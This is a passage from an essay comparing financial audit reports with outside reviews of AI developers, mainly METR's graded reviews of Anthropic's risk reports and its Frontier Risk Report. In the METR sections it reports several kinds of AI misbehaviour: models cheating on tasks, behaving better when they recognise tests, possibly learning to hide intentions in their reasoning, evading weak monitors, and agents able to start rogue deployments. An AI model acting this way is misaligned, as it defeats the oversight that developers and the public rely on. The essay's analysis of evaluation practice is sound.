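An effect might have been easier to find at smaller companies, because fewer analysts follow them and an auditor's comments are more likely to contain new information. A follow-up by the same group found a slight rise in trading volume when the rule began to apply to AIM companies in 2017, but the result depended on how the group measured the reaction.

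Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson tried to explain why investors in Britain did not react. They first checked whether investors were slow to react, and found no sign of a reaction over the following months. They then checked whether the risks were irrelevant to a company's value, and found that the risks reflected real uncertainty about the accounts. Finally, they searched each company's earlier annual reports, earnings announcements and conference calls, and found that the company had already disclosed the vast majority of the risks its auditor listed.

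The study found no effect, and its sample was large enough to detect an average price movement of about 0.19% for each additional risk, or 19 pence on a £100 share. Any effect on the average company's price was therefore probably very small.

Studies in other countries conflict. Hong Kong adopted the longer report a year before mainland China, so Liao and colleagues (2019) used each market as a comparison for the other and found no gain in information or audit quality. But Goh and colleagues (2019) found a market reaction in mainland China, and Zeng and colleagues (2020) found better audits there. Minutti-Meza suggests that the choice of comparison group may partly explain the difference, because the latter two studies relied on only about 90 mainland companies also listed in Hong Kong. In New Zealand, Li and colleagues (2019) found better audits and higher fees after the change, but they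 had a small sample and no comparison group.

The American evidence is also mixed. Burke and colleagues (2020) found no detectable market reaction to critical audit matters at the largest companies, and no overall change in audit quality. Klevak and colleagues (2020) found that the market's reaction to an annual report varied with the characteristics of its critical audit matters. But they compared companies with each other only after the rule took effect, so their study is weak evidence that the rule caused the reaction. *Extended audit reports*, an interview on the website of the British accountancy body ICAEW, quotes Minutti-Meza's conclusion that the system is "not producing incremental information".

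### Why auditors added so little

The rules discourage auditors from reporting new information. Auditors must choose key audit matters from the subjects they have discussed with the company's audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts. According to Minutti-Meza, those subjects mostly come from familiar sources, such as the company's own list of difficult estimates, last year's audit and the audit firm's catalogue of common risks. The international standard also advises auditors to avoid inappropriately giving "original information", meaning anything about the company that it has not already published.

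The PCAOB allows American auditors to include such information if they need it to explain a matter. Some people objected that providing it was the managers' job and would expose confidential facts. The board kept the permission but thought it likely that auditors "will generally not have incentives" to use it.

Minutti-Meza's explanation is that nobody pays an auditor more for a revealing report, and readers can't easily tell whether an auditor who agrees with the managers did a careful audit or a lazy one. An auditor who publicly contradicts the managers may lose the client, and shareholders may use what it wrote, or failed to write, in a lawsuit. The longer report gave auditors more space but didn't remove those risks. An evaluator who already fears for its reputation has no reason to use extra space for anything that could later look wrong.

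Researchers have tested whether the fear of lawsuits is justified by asking people to act as jurors in invented cases where an auditor missed an error, with conflicting results. In one experiment, jurors blamed the auditor more if it had listed the relevant subject as a critical audit matter, presumably because it had known about the risk. In two others, they blamed it less because it had given a warning. Vinson and colleagues (2019) found that jurors judged an auditor more harshly if it had listed a matter and later removed it than if it had kept it in the report. That gives auditors a reason to keep listing the same matters even when the risk has fallen.

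Kend and Nguyen (2020) found that audit reports for 70% of the Australian companies they studied listed the same key audit matters in 2018 as in 2017. Some repetition is to be expected, since a mining company's difficult estimates, for example, don't change much from year to year. But readers can't use a matter to track a risk if it appears every year whether the risk is rising or falling.

The audit report on Carillion, a large British construction contractor, shows that an auditor can choose the right subjects and still tell readers little. KPMG's report on the 2016 accounts listed three key audit matters, including revenue from construction contracts and the value of goodwill, the premium Carillion paid for companies it bought. Carillion revealed severe financial problems in 2017 and collapsed the following year. Critics accused KPMG of failing to challenge the managers' assumptions about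 contract revenue and goodwill. In Minutti-Meza's view, the report's wording was unlikely to have made investors look harder at the estimates. KPMG told readers that contract revenue was hard to judge, which is true of any construction company, but not whether Carillion's figure was reasonable or optimistic.

Extra disclosure may even make auditors less demanding. Asbahr and Ruhnke (2019) gave auditors an accounting estimate to review and found that they proposed smaller corrections when the estimate would be reported as a key audit matter. The auditors seemed to treat the disclosure as permission to correct less. An AI evaluator that had described a weakness deep in a long report might likewise feel less need to insist that the developer fix it.

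### Evidence that the longer reports helped

Some researchers think the British reform achieved more. Reid and colleagues (2019) found that after it, companies' profits contained fewer unexplained accounting adjustments, and companies were less likely to narrowly meet or beat analysts' forecasts, a common sign that managers have nudged the figures. Audit costs did not rise noticeably. Compliance Week, reporting research with the same findings, suggested that the new reports had given auditors more leverage over managers. If an auditor warns managers that a problem will have to go in the report, they may correct the figures, which helps readers even if the published paragraph is dull.

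Gutierrez and colleagues dispute these results. They found that the fall in accounting adjustments depended on how researchers calculated it and which years they included, and they could not reproduce the other improvements. Minutti-Meza, whose review favours the sceptical side, co-wrote that study. The two sides disagree about audit quality, but neither found that fees rose, which makes it less likely that auditors were doing much more work.

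Lenders may have gained more than shareholders. Porumb and colleagues (2019) found that British companies with expanded reports got loans on less strict terms, and that companies with fewer listed risks did slightly better than those with many. A bank deciding on one loan may read an audit report much more closely than the average shareholder does, so lenders could have gained from the expanded reports even though the effect on share prices was small.

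In the United States, Burke and colleagues found that companies changed the footnotes that their auditors' critical audit matters referred to. The PCAOB had hoped for this indirect benefit. These changes also complicate the studies of market reactions, because investors won't react to the auditor's version if the company has already published the information to avoid being contradicted.

Laboratory experiments are more encouraging than the market data. In a study by Christensen and colleagues (2014), amateur investors who read a critical audit matter were more likely to change their decision than those who read the same information elsewhere in the annual report. The effect weakened if the auditor then said it had resolved the issue. Elliott and colleagues (2020) found that people valued companies with better financial reporting more highly when the auditor's comments let them see the difference.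 Those comments helped readers grade the company, which most real key audit matters don't.

### KPMG's graduated findings

One audit firm, KPMG, did try to publish grades. Its report on the 2013 accounts of Rolls-Royce, the British engine maker, went beyond the FRC's new rule by including what KPMG had found on each major risk. These "graduated findings" place each of the managers' important estimates on a scale from cautious through balanced to optimistic. KPMG ran two other pilots that year.

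Suppose a company has a profit of £150 million before counting a lawsuit that could reasonably cost it anywhere from £40 million to £80 million. It can report a profit anywhere from £70 million to £110 million and get a clean opinion. If it sets aside £45 million and reports £105 million, readers can learn that the profit is near the top of the range from a finding of "optimistic", but not from a description of how the auditor checked the lawyers' letters.

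According to KPMG's head of audit, shareholders were most interested in the few audit reports that included findings (Accountancy Age, *Extended audit and audit committee reports produce varied results*, 2014). In September 2014, KPMG invited all its listed clients to have findings in their reports (Accountancy Age, *KPMG overhauls approach to its audit reports*, 2014). The firm dismissed the traditional report as a "binary yes/no opinion" written in boilerplate language.

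A client had to accept the invitation before the final audit work began, so it couldn't wait for its grades and publish them only if they were good. But managers usually know whether their estimates lean towards optimism, and those who expected an unflattering grade could decline. Hardly any company published grades, so declining did not look suspicious and unravelling never began.

Progress was slow. The FRC's *Extended auditor's reports* (2016), a review of 278 reports, welcomed a trend towards publishing findings but noted that innovation had slowed in the second year. *Independent Review into the Quality and Effectiveness of Audit* (Brydon, 2019), written for the British government, named nine companies that had adopted graduated findings by August 2019, almost five years after KPMG's general invitation. They included the outsourcing firm Serco and the investment trust Scottish Mortgage.

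In its *2018 Transparency Report* (2018), KPMG agreed with the complaint that audit reports give a binary opinion. The firm was working towards graduated findings for all its clients in the FTSE 350, an index of large British companies, for financial years ending in December 2019. KPMG's *UK Transparency Report 2019* (2020) still described these findings as something the firm was "offering", ahead of its competitors. Neither the British nor the American regulator had made them compulsory.

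Brydon welcomed the findings but recommended leaving them to the market, without a common framework. A framework would make grades comparable between companies, but Brydon thought auditors would hide behind it and produce a new kind of boilerplate. Without one, a reader cannot be sure that two auditors mean the same thing by "balanced".

The review distinguished grading the estimates from grading the overall opinion. Most users of accounts wanted to keep a single clear opinion, and Brydon agreed. Loan agreements often require a clean opinion, so a scale of five would leave borrowers and banks arguing over which ones counted. Some people also told the review that auditors who could give a slightly lower grade would do so to avoid conflict with clients, instead of insisting on a correction. Under a pass-fail opinion, auditors and clients have to confront the disagreement.

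More ambitious proposals have been taken up less than graduated findings. In 2012 three organisations, including the accountancy body ACCA, proposed "Confidence Accounting", in which companies would publish ranges of possible values instead of single figures and auditors would check the ranges. Brydon found that nobody seemed to have adopted it, and traced the underlying ideas back to at least 1977. He asked auditors to include in their own reports the ranges around the most uncertain estimates.

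American auditors may publish findings too, and the PCAOB encourages them to consider doing so. But it also told them to avoid wording that implies a separate opinion on an individual item. A grade such as "optimistic" comes close to implying one, so a cautious auditor has good reason to leave it out.

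## What outside reviewers of AI companies can and do say

Outside reviewers of AI companies don't have to sign a standard opinion, so they can publish the kind of graded findings that most of KPMG's clients declined. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has done this repeatedly, and its *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. These reviews show how frank a reviewer can be about a developer whose cooperation it still needs.

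### Grading an argument claim by claim

The first review concerned a trial report that Anthropic wrote as practice for possible future obligations. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe.

METR agreed, but it also graded 16 of the claims behind that conclusion. For each claim, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records whether Anthropic provided enough information, whether its reasoning was sound and whether METR agreed. The review calls a fault "minor" if it is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, "significant" if it casts real doubt on a claim but not on the main conclusion, and "critical" if it is severe enough to make METR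 reject that conclusion.

METR used much the same system in March 2026 for Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and in May for the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It found no critical faults in any of the three. The table shows the number of findings at each of the other grades, with the May figures taken from the updated version of that review.

| Review | Claims graded | Agreed | Mostly agreed | Uncertain | Claims with significant faults in reasoning |
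|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| March 2026 | 15 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| May 2026 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

In all three reviews METR agreed with Anthropic about the overall risk, so a reader who got only that verdict would have seen no change. However, the share of claims that METR graded as having significant faults rose from about a fifth to more than half. This comparison is rough, because METR chose which claims to grade and the reports covered different risks, but METR's written comments also became more critical. In October METR thought Anthropic's evidence was rigorous enough in total to support the conclusion. In March it wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

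In March, METR most doubted the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* explains that models may recognise artificial tests and behave better in them. METR also knew of some less serious misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. While measuring how long a task the model could handle, METR had found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not run or checked the two sets in the same way.

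A regulator deciding whether to rely on the same tests for a much stronger model would need to know this, even if a company deciding whether to use Opus 4.6 might not.

### Agreement with the conclusion but not the argument

In its May review, METR agreed with Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. But it found the evidence in the report inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had had only that evidence. It was persuaded by its own tests of the model and by the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field.

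Anthropic's case rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Its most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the most reassuring answer staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

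An employee who thought the chance was 1% therefore had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 49%. If all 16 had put it at 40%, Anthropic could still have written that none of them believed the model met the threshold. Publishing every answer would not have revealed these estimates, because the survey didn't collect them. An easy fix, which METR suggested, would be to add an option for a chance below 1% or let staff enter any percentage.

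Five of the 16 respondents did not choose "unlikely" at first. Three thought the model would probably be able to replace a researcher within three months, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But Anthropic followed up only on the worrying answers, so it would not have found mistakes among the reassuring ones. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

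One of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic said this person had clearly been answering something different, and counted the missing answer as a no. METR wrote that the accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one had not directly answered. In March, METR itself had reported that all five changed their answers to no. It discovered the mistake only after Anthropic gave it more detail, so a reviewer that sees only a developer's summary can end up repeating the developer's errors.

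The wording of the survey may also have influenced the answers. Its title named the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR was sceptical that staff could judge these effects accurately, because it had found in earlier trials that software developers misjudge how much AI helps them.

METR also criticised Anthropic for arguing only that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, a weakness that a better survey would not have fixed. Progress could accelerate enormously if people still chose the direction but AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results. The threshold in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy does cover a dramatic acceleration of this kind.

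A bare "agree" would have hidden all of these faults. They matter a great deal to a board member deciding whether a staff survey is good enough evidence for the next model, though hardly at all to a reader who only wants to know whether Opus 4.6 was dangerous. METR's agreement also depended partly on months of public use, which no reviewer can observe before a release, so its verdict in May doesn't show that it would have agreed in February, when Anthropic had to decide.

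### What changed before publication

Some criticisms never reach readers because the developer fixes the problem first. An earlier draft of the October 2025 review listed 17 minor and six significant faults. The published version listed nine minor and three significant ones, largely because Anthropic had revised its report in the meantime.

METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, since a model penalized for revealing bad intentions may learn to hide them. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. METR reports that when it asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

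METR's readers can find out how much had to be corrected, which a clean audit opinion doesn't show. In March and May 2026, METR published two versions of its review, one of Anthropic's original report and one that allowed for the changes Anthropic was expected to make. It recommended the first version to readers. The second version dropped two significant and six minor faults in March, and the complaint about the missing answer in May.

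METR also marked several places where private information from Anthropic had changed its mind. In one case, Anthropic told it that a test of the model's ability to carry out secret side tasks had methodological problems and the true score was probably lower than the published one. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments had undiscovered problems, and a single pass-fail verdict could not have recorded both changes.

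### Money, access and the right to edit

Donors fund METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need fees from the companies it reviews. But according to METR, those companies provide the access and computing tokens it uses in its evaluations and research. If METR is biased towards developers, the most likely cause is its need for continued access.

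Secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn about this relationship. METR (2026) says it sorts information into six confidentiality levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, including which developer made it, and they use codenames to discuss it. Outsiders therefore can't count the assessments that began but never led to a publication.

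The terms on which METR publishes have varied.

| Published | Work | What the developer could do to the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Review of the pilot report | Check it before publication, on the informal understanding that this was to protect secrets | No changes |
| March 2026 | Review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Redact it or veto publication | METR reworded one minor point |
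| May 2026 | Review of the section on automated research | Redact it or veto publication | No redactions |
| May 2026 | Frontier Risk Report | Redact or anonymise the company's own non-public information | METR removed some details, not all of them marked |
| September 2026 | Summary for the Opus 5.5 system card | Review and edit it | METR approved the final text |
| October 2026 | Review of the August section on misalignment | Redact it or veto publication | Minor changes, no redactions |
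| November 2026 | Assessment of how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic never used its veto on the published reviews, but the veto may still have had an effect. METR knew about it while writing, and nobody outside would have read a review that Anthropic blocked. The veto was less dangerous in the spring of 2026 because Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way. Readers would have noticed if none appeared and could have drawn their own conclusions.

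METR (2026) worked without pay on the Opus 5.5 summary and tested the model for ten business days. It wrote that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. Like the British AI Security Institute, METR supplied evidence and left the pass-fail verdict to someone else.

### Four companies in one report

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR studied whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it hard to stop.

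The companies had no right to approve METR's public report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements. METR sent them a draft a week before publication, only as notice. Each company had already received a private report and decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

But any company could have withdrawn before approving the use of that information, without the public finding out. The companies with the most to hide have the most reason to withdraw. If half of all companies had a serious weakness and half of those withdrew quietly, only a third of the remaining companies would have it. Readers who assumed the participants were typical would then be too optimistic about the industry.

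METR was unusually open about how its need for good relationships with companies had affected the report. Partly to protect those relationships, it let companies leave silently. It also set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, noting one only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. As a result, it removed several interesting details without telling readers where.

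METR also left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, though a customer choosing between two of them, or an insurer setting different prices for each, would want those comparisons. In effect, METR pooled the companies' results to keep all four willing to take part.

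### More access, fewer details

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants outside evaluators to study information it can't publish, and then share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but the first did not use this new access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions when the company checked the review before publication.

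The second review, of the section on automated research, came out on 5 November and was based on much deeper access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, something Anthropic had not declared in August. Five days after the review came out, Anthropic told the American securities regulator that it had met its AI research threshold.

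Reporting only that a result is below a threshold can hide how close it is. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a best estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, which a reader of the public report could not have distinguished from 1.5. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

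METR published a separate assessment of the pace of Anthropic's research on the same day. According to Brinsa, most of the team thought that by October the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the earlier pace. In the example from Anthropic's policy, a normal year brings a ninefold gain, so a year at 1.3 times the normal rate would bring a gain of about 17-fold, and a year at three times the rate would bring a 729-fold gain.

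METR's main statistical estimate of the acceleration in research was 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. The team also estimated that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the increase, but stressed that this was uncertain. METR published figures that others can criticise and told readers that its own staff disagreed, whereas an evaluator afraid of looking wrong could have written only that research had "accelerated".

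Much of this detail is lost when other people summarise it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarises the finding as development "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. Someone who read only that sentence would not know that 1.3 was also a reasonable estimate.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that its reviewers could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore could not check much of the evidence, but METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

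Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion from METR's. This makes METR's conclusion a worse substitute for the evidence than it would have been if the evidence were unambiguous. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged this problem but defended the redactions as commercially necessary.

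Anthropic had less control over METR's text in November than in the spring, yet it removed far more, probably because deeper access gives a reviewer more secrets to write about. Greater independence and access can therefore make a reviewer's conclusions more trustworthy but harder for anyone else to check.

In September, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argued in a personal capacity that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, as scientists do (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). If an evaluator publishes only a broad judgment about a company, outsiders can't easily tell whether it investigated properly. Publishing the evidence would help them identify competent evaluators and make it harder for companies to get away with choosing friendly ones. Cotra also thinks companies' current safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to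 verify cleanly, so evaluators should spend more of their time producing new evidence.

### What the rules ask for

Anthropic's policy requires outside review only in some circumstances. When the company introduced version 3.0 in February 2026, it said that its models did not yet require such a review and that it was running trials with reviewers in the meantime. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, can also request a review, but Mowshowitz noted in August that it had not requested one for that month's report. METR's two reviews of the report do not cover its sections on chemical and biological weapons, where an outside opinion might be especially useful because the public sees so little of the evidence.

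In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic asks for reviewers who have reputational reasons to be candid. Whether reputation encourages candour depends on what readers can see. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, experts hide the strength of their evidence because readers judge them only by later events. But if a reviewer publishes its reasoning, other researchers can judge that reasoning immediately, and a reviewer that overlooks an obvious flaw will look careless. Reputation is therefore more likely to encourage candour in a review like the one in May, in which readers could follow the criticism of the survey, than in one with most of its evidence redacted.

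Anthropic also wrote in October that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial part of this standard. The operational part is harder for any evaluator to meet, because only the developer can provide access to its unreleased models.

In their January 2026 auditing proposal, Brundage and colleagues say reviewers should tell readers how far to trust a conclusion. They define four assurance levels. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, auditors check the company continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The levels grade the strength of the audit, not the danger of the model, so a dangerous model could receive an audit at the highest level.

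For example, a regulator might think before an audit that there is a 10% chance that a company has a serious hidden problem. A quick audit would find such a problem half the time, and a thorough one 95% of the time. Neither ever raises a false alarm. The chance of a problem falls to about 5% if the quick audit finds nothing, and to about 0.6% if the thorough one does. Both auditors would write that they had found no serious problem, so the regulator couldn't tell the two results apart unless the reports also gave an assurance level.

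The grade still leaves out what the auditors found. Two companies with the same conclusion and assurance level could differ as much as Alder and Birch, the invented models with identical verdicts. Readers need to know how dangerous the model seems and how well the auditors could have detected an error in that judgment.

Governments are also starting to require outside checks. From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large AI developers. If auditors only have to say whether a company followed its own safety framework, the result could resemble a clean opinion in a financial audit, and a company with weak rules could pass by following them. Readers would learn more from a list of the failures the auditor found and how serious they were.

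The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) focuses more on testing than on a verdict. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose large-scale risks. Exceptions include cases where a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or where the company has searched for suitable evaluators and found none. Companies give any evaluators' reports to the EU's AI Office, subject to confidentiality, so the office could receive graded evidence even when the public gets only a summary.

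### Do reviewers hold back?

METR's reviews contradict the strongest version of the reputational theory, in which an expert can credibly send only two messages. METR has published grades, ranges, disagreements among its staff and detailed criticism of a company that could have vetoed the text. It has also found faults at other companies. In October 2026, it reported several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents.

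The evidence better supports the weaker claim that evaluators publish most of what they think but leave out some of what would annoy a developer. METR's account of the Frontier Risk Report is the most direct evidence, although a careful scientist with nothing to lose might also omit a claim that was hard to defend and not very relevant. METR's reluctance to compare companies is harder to explain this way, because comparisons would have been useful to many readers.

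METR's overall conclusions are weak evidence for or against its independence. It agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026. A reviewer who never dared to disagree would have produced this record, but so would many honest ones. An honest reviewer who disagreed with one report in ten would still have a 66% chance of agreeing with four in a row. Criticising an argument also strains the relationship with the developer less than rejecting its conclusion. A harder test of a reviewer's independence will come when a developer wants to release a model and says the risk is low, but the reviewer thinks it is high.

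The published reviews may make outside review look better than it is as a whole, because of how they were selected. All five reviews of risk reports came from one reviewer and concerned one developer, which chose to invite that reviewer. A company that expected a damning review could have avoided asking for one, and a timid evaluator may never have published anything detailed enough to criticise.

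The survey of Anthropic's staff suggests that coarse messages can also start inside a company, even if nobody intends it. An outside reviewer found this because Anthropic shared the survey questions.

METR wrote a private report for each company in the Frontier Risk exercise, as well as the public one. Comparing them might show how much METR left out of the public report and whether the omissions were mostly unflattering, but only METR has all the reports.

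## Keeping a decision line while reporting the evidence

Many people who know how much a pass-fail verdict leaves out still prefer it to a detailed report, for good reasons. Most of these reasons concern what happens after the evaluation. They support deciding in advance what a developer must do at a given result, which doesn't require hiding the result.

### The case for a bare verdict

Commercial pressure is the best reason for a fixed line. Suppose a developer has promised to hold back any model with more than a 25% chance of doubling a novice's success, and a week before a launch the evaluators put the chance at 28%. Executives can argue that 28% is hardly more than 25%, and later that the next model's 31% is hardly more than 28%. A fixed line stops this argument because the developer decided what to do at 28% before anyone knew the result. Chris Painter of METR worried about losing this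 protection when Anthropic rewrote its policy.

The decision line would work just as well with the 28% printed beside it, and might work better, because anyone could check that the developer had kept its promise. If the evaluators publish only the verdict, the pressure shifts to them, and they can write "below" without anyone outside seeing the figure. One drawback of publishing the figure is that a narrow miss invites an appeal. A developer could guard against that by showing its board only the verdict until the board has acted on it, then publishing the rest.

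Both fine-grained scores and bare pass-fail verdicts can make evaluators seem more certain than they are. A risk score of 6.3 out of 10 looks exact even if it rests on nine successes in a small trial, and a pass suggests that the evaluators know which side of the line the model is on. Reporting a range such as "0.6 to 4 times" is better than replacing the score with a verdict, because the range shows how uncertain they are.

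Detailed results might also help developers tune their models to the test. If a developer learns that a model did worryingly well on one set of questions, it can train the model until those questions no longer detect the ability, even though the model still has it. Barr (2025), a Federal Reserve governor, describes in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* how some American banks did something similar with the Federal Reserve's yearly test, which estimates a bank's losses in an imagined recession. In the late 2010s, these banks bought cheap, short-term protection against a recession much like the imagined one. This cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, but renewing the protection in a real recession would have been far too expensive.

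The Fed's test was pass-fail when banks gamed it, so a coarse result did not prevent gaming. To game the test, the banks needed to know roughly what it would cover. Barr therefore opposes publishing the Fed's models in full, which he compares to handing out the questions in advance, but he wants the Fed to keep publishing each bank's results. AI evaluators could likewise keep their questions secret and publish the scores.

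Readers also need to know what to do, and a verdict in the first line can give that instruction to a hospital manager with only ten minutes to spare. Including the figures would not necessarily confuse the manager. Harbaugh and Rasmusen report that a 2005 law required the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, to consider replacing the exact figures on appliances' energy labels with stars. The agency reviewed the research, ran its own tests and concluded that consumers learned most from the exact expected cost of the energy. Choosing a refrigerator is easier than judging the risk of a biological attack, but the finding suggests that ordinary readers can use a number if it is in units they care about.

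A simple label can also be repeated without its qualifications. In the system card for its 2024 model GPT-4o, OpenAI rated the model's persuasion risk as "Medium". The text version had only "marginally" crossed the line from low risk, and the voice version was still below it. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, points out that the category may spread more easily than the qualification. The rating would have been harder to separate from its evidence if it had read "Medium, just above the line for text and below it for voice".

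Some details are too dangerous to publish. An account of where novices got stuck in making a virus, and how a model helped them past it, could be useful to an attacker. The statement that a model has a 28% chance of doubling a novice's success includes no biological details, but attackers could still use it to choose a model, so evaluators may sometimes need to delay publishing such a figure until safeguards are in place. These dangers justify withholding particular facts for a time, but not reducing every result to pass or fail.

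### When coarse grades tell readers more

Harbaugh and Rasmusen's argument is stronger because it applies to the report itself. Buyers can learn more from coarse certificates than from exact scores, because more sellers agree to be tested. The same reasoning applies to developers who know how safe their models are. Suppose models are spread evenly along a safety scale from 0 to 1, and the developer's loss from an evaluation, in staff time and disclosed secrets, equals what the developer would gain if readers thought its model 0.4 safer.

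Readers assume that an untested model has the average safety of all untested models. If the evaluator publishes exact scores and every developer above some level x applies for testing, the untested models average x/2. A developer at x therefore gains x/2 from being tested. It applies only if that gain is at least 0.4, so x is 0.8. Four in five developers do not apply, and readers know only that their models are between 0 and 0.8.

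If the evaluator reports only whether a model is above 0.5, a pass is worth 0.5, so every developer above that line applies. A developer at 0.55 would have refused an exact score, but it accepts a pass because the safest models get the same grade.

An "honours" scheme does better still. It gives a plain pass to models between 0.4 and 0.8 and an exact score to those above 0.8. Readers estimate the safety of a model with a plain pass at 0.6 and that of an untested model at 0.2, so a pass raises their estimate by 0.4, which just covers the cost. Every developer with a model above 0.4 therefore applies, and readers learn exactly how safe the models above 0.8 are. The table shows how much of the readers' original uncertainty, measured as variance, each scheme removes at different costs.

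| Cost of being tested | Exact scores | Pass-fail at 0.5 | Honours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 75% | more than 99% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 75% | 98% |
| 0.3 | 78% | 75% | 95% |
| 0.4 | 49% | 75% | 87% |

Pass-fail beats exact scores only when the cost of testing is above about 0.31. Harbaugh and Rasmusen proved that when testing is voluntary and costly, publishing exact scores is never the best policy, whatever the spread of quality. The best scheme is always either pass-fail or honours, and pass-fail can be the best if the cost is high and poor quality is common.

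This is a reason for AI evaluators to accept some coarseness as long as developers can refuse to be tested. It would disappear if the law required testing, because evaluators would no longer need to persuade developers to take part. Harbaugh and Rasmusen contrast the voluntary American label Energy Star, which shows only that a product meets a standard, with the compulsory EnergyGuide, which gives exact figures. Reducing the burden of testing would also weaken the case for coarse grades, for example by giving evaluators a secure way to work with a developer's secrets. Even when testing is very burdensome, the honours scheme usually lets an evaluator publish exact results for the models that pass most clearly.

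### Reports with more than a verdict

Evaluators give coarse results because their reporting forms have too little room, their evidence is thin, or they prefer not to say more. A new kind of report may fix only one of these problems.

The simplest change is to print the estimate, its range and the threshold beside the verdict. Readers could then tell Alder from Birch, and those with different stakes could apply their own cutoffs. This solves the problem of a form with too little room for the evidence, but it does little about an evaluator who has reasons to hold back. Such an evaluator can skew the estimate, or give a range so wide that no later result could contradict it. A developer that chooses the test can also pick a task so hard that almost nobody finishes it with or without the model, which makes the model look far from the threshold.

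Readers can discourage uselessly wide ranges by scoring them once the result is known. A common penalty for 90% ranges is the width of the range plus 20 times any distance by which the result falls outside it. Suppose an evaluator gives a 90% range of 50 to 60 for a model's score on a rerun, and the model scores 62. The penalty is 10 for the width plus 40 for the miss, or 50 in total. A range of 0 to 100 would have contained the result, but its penalty would have been 100.

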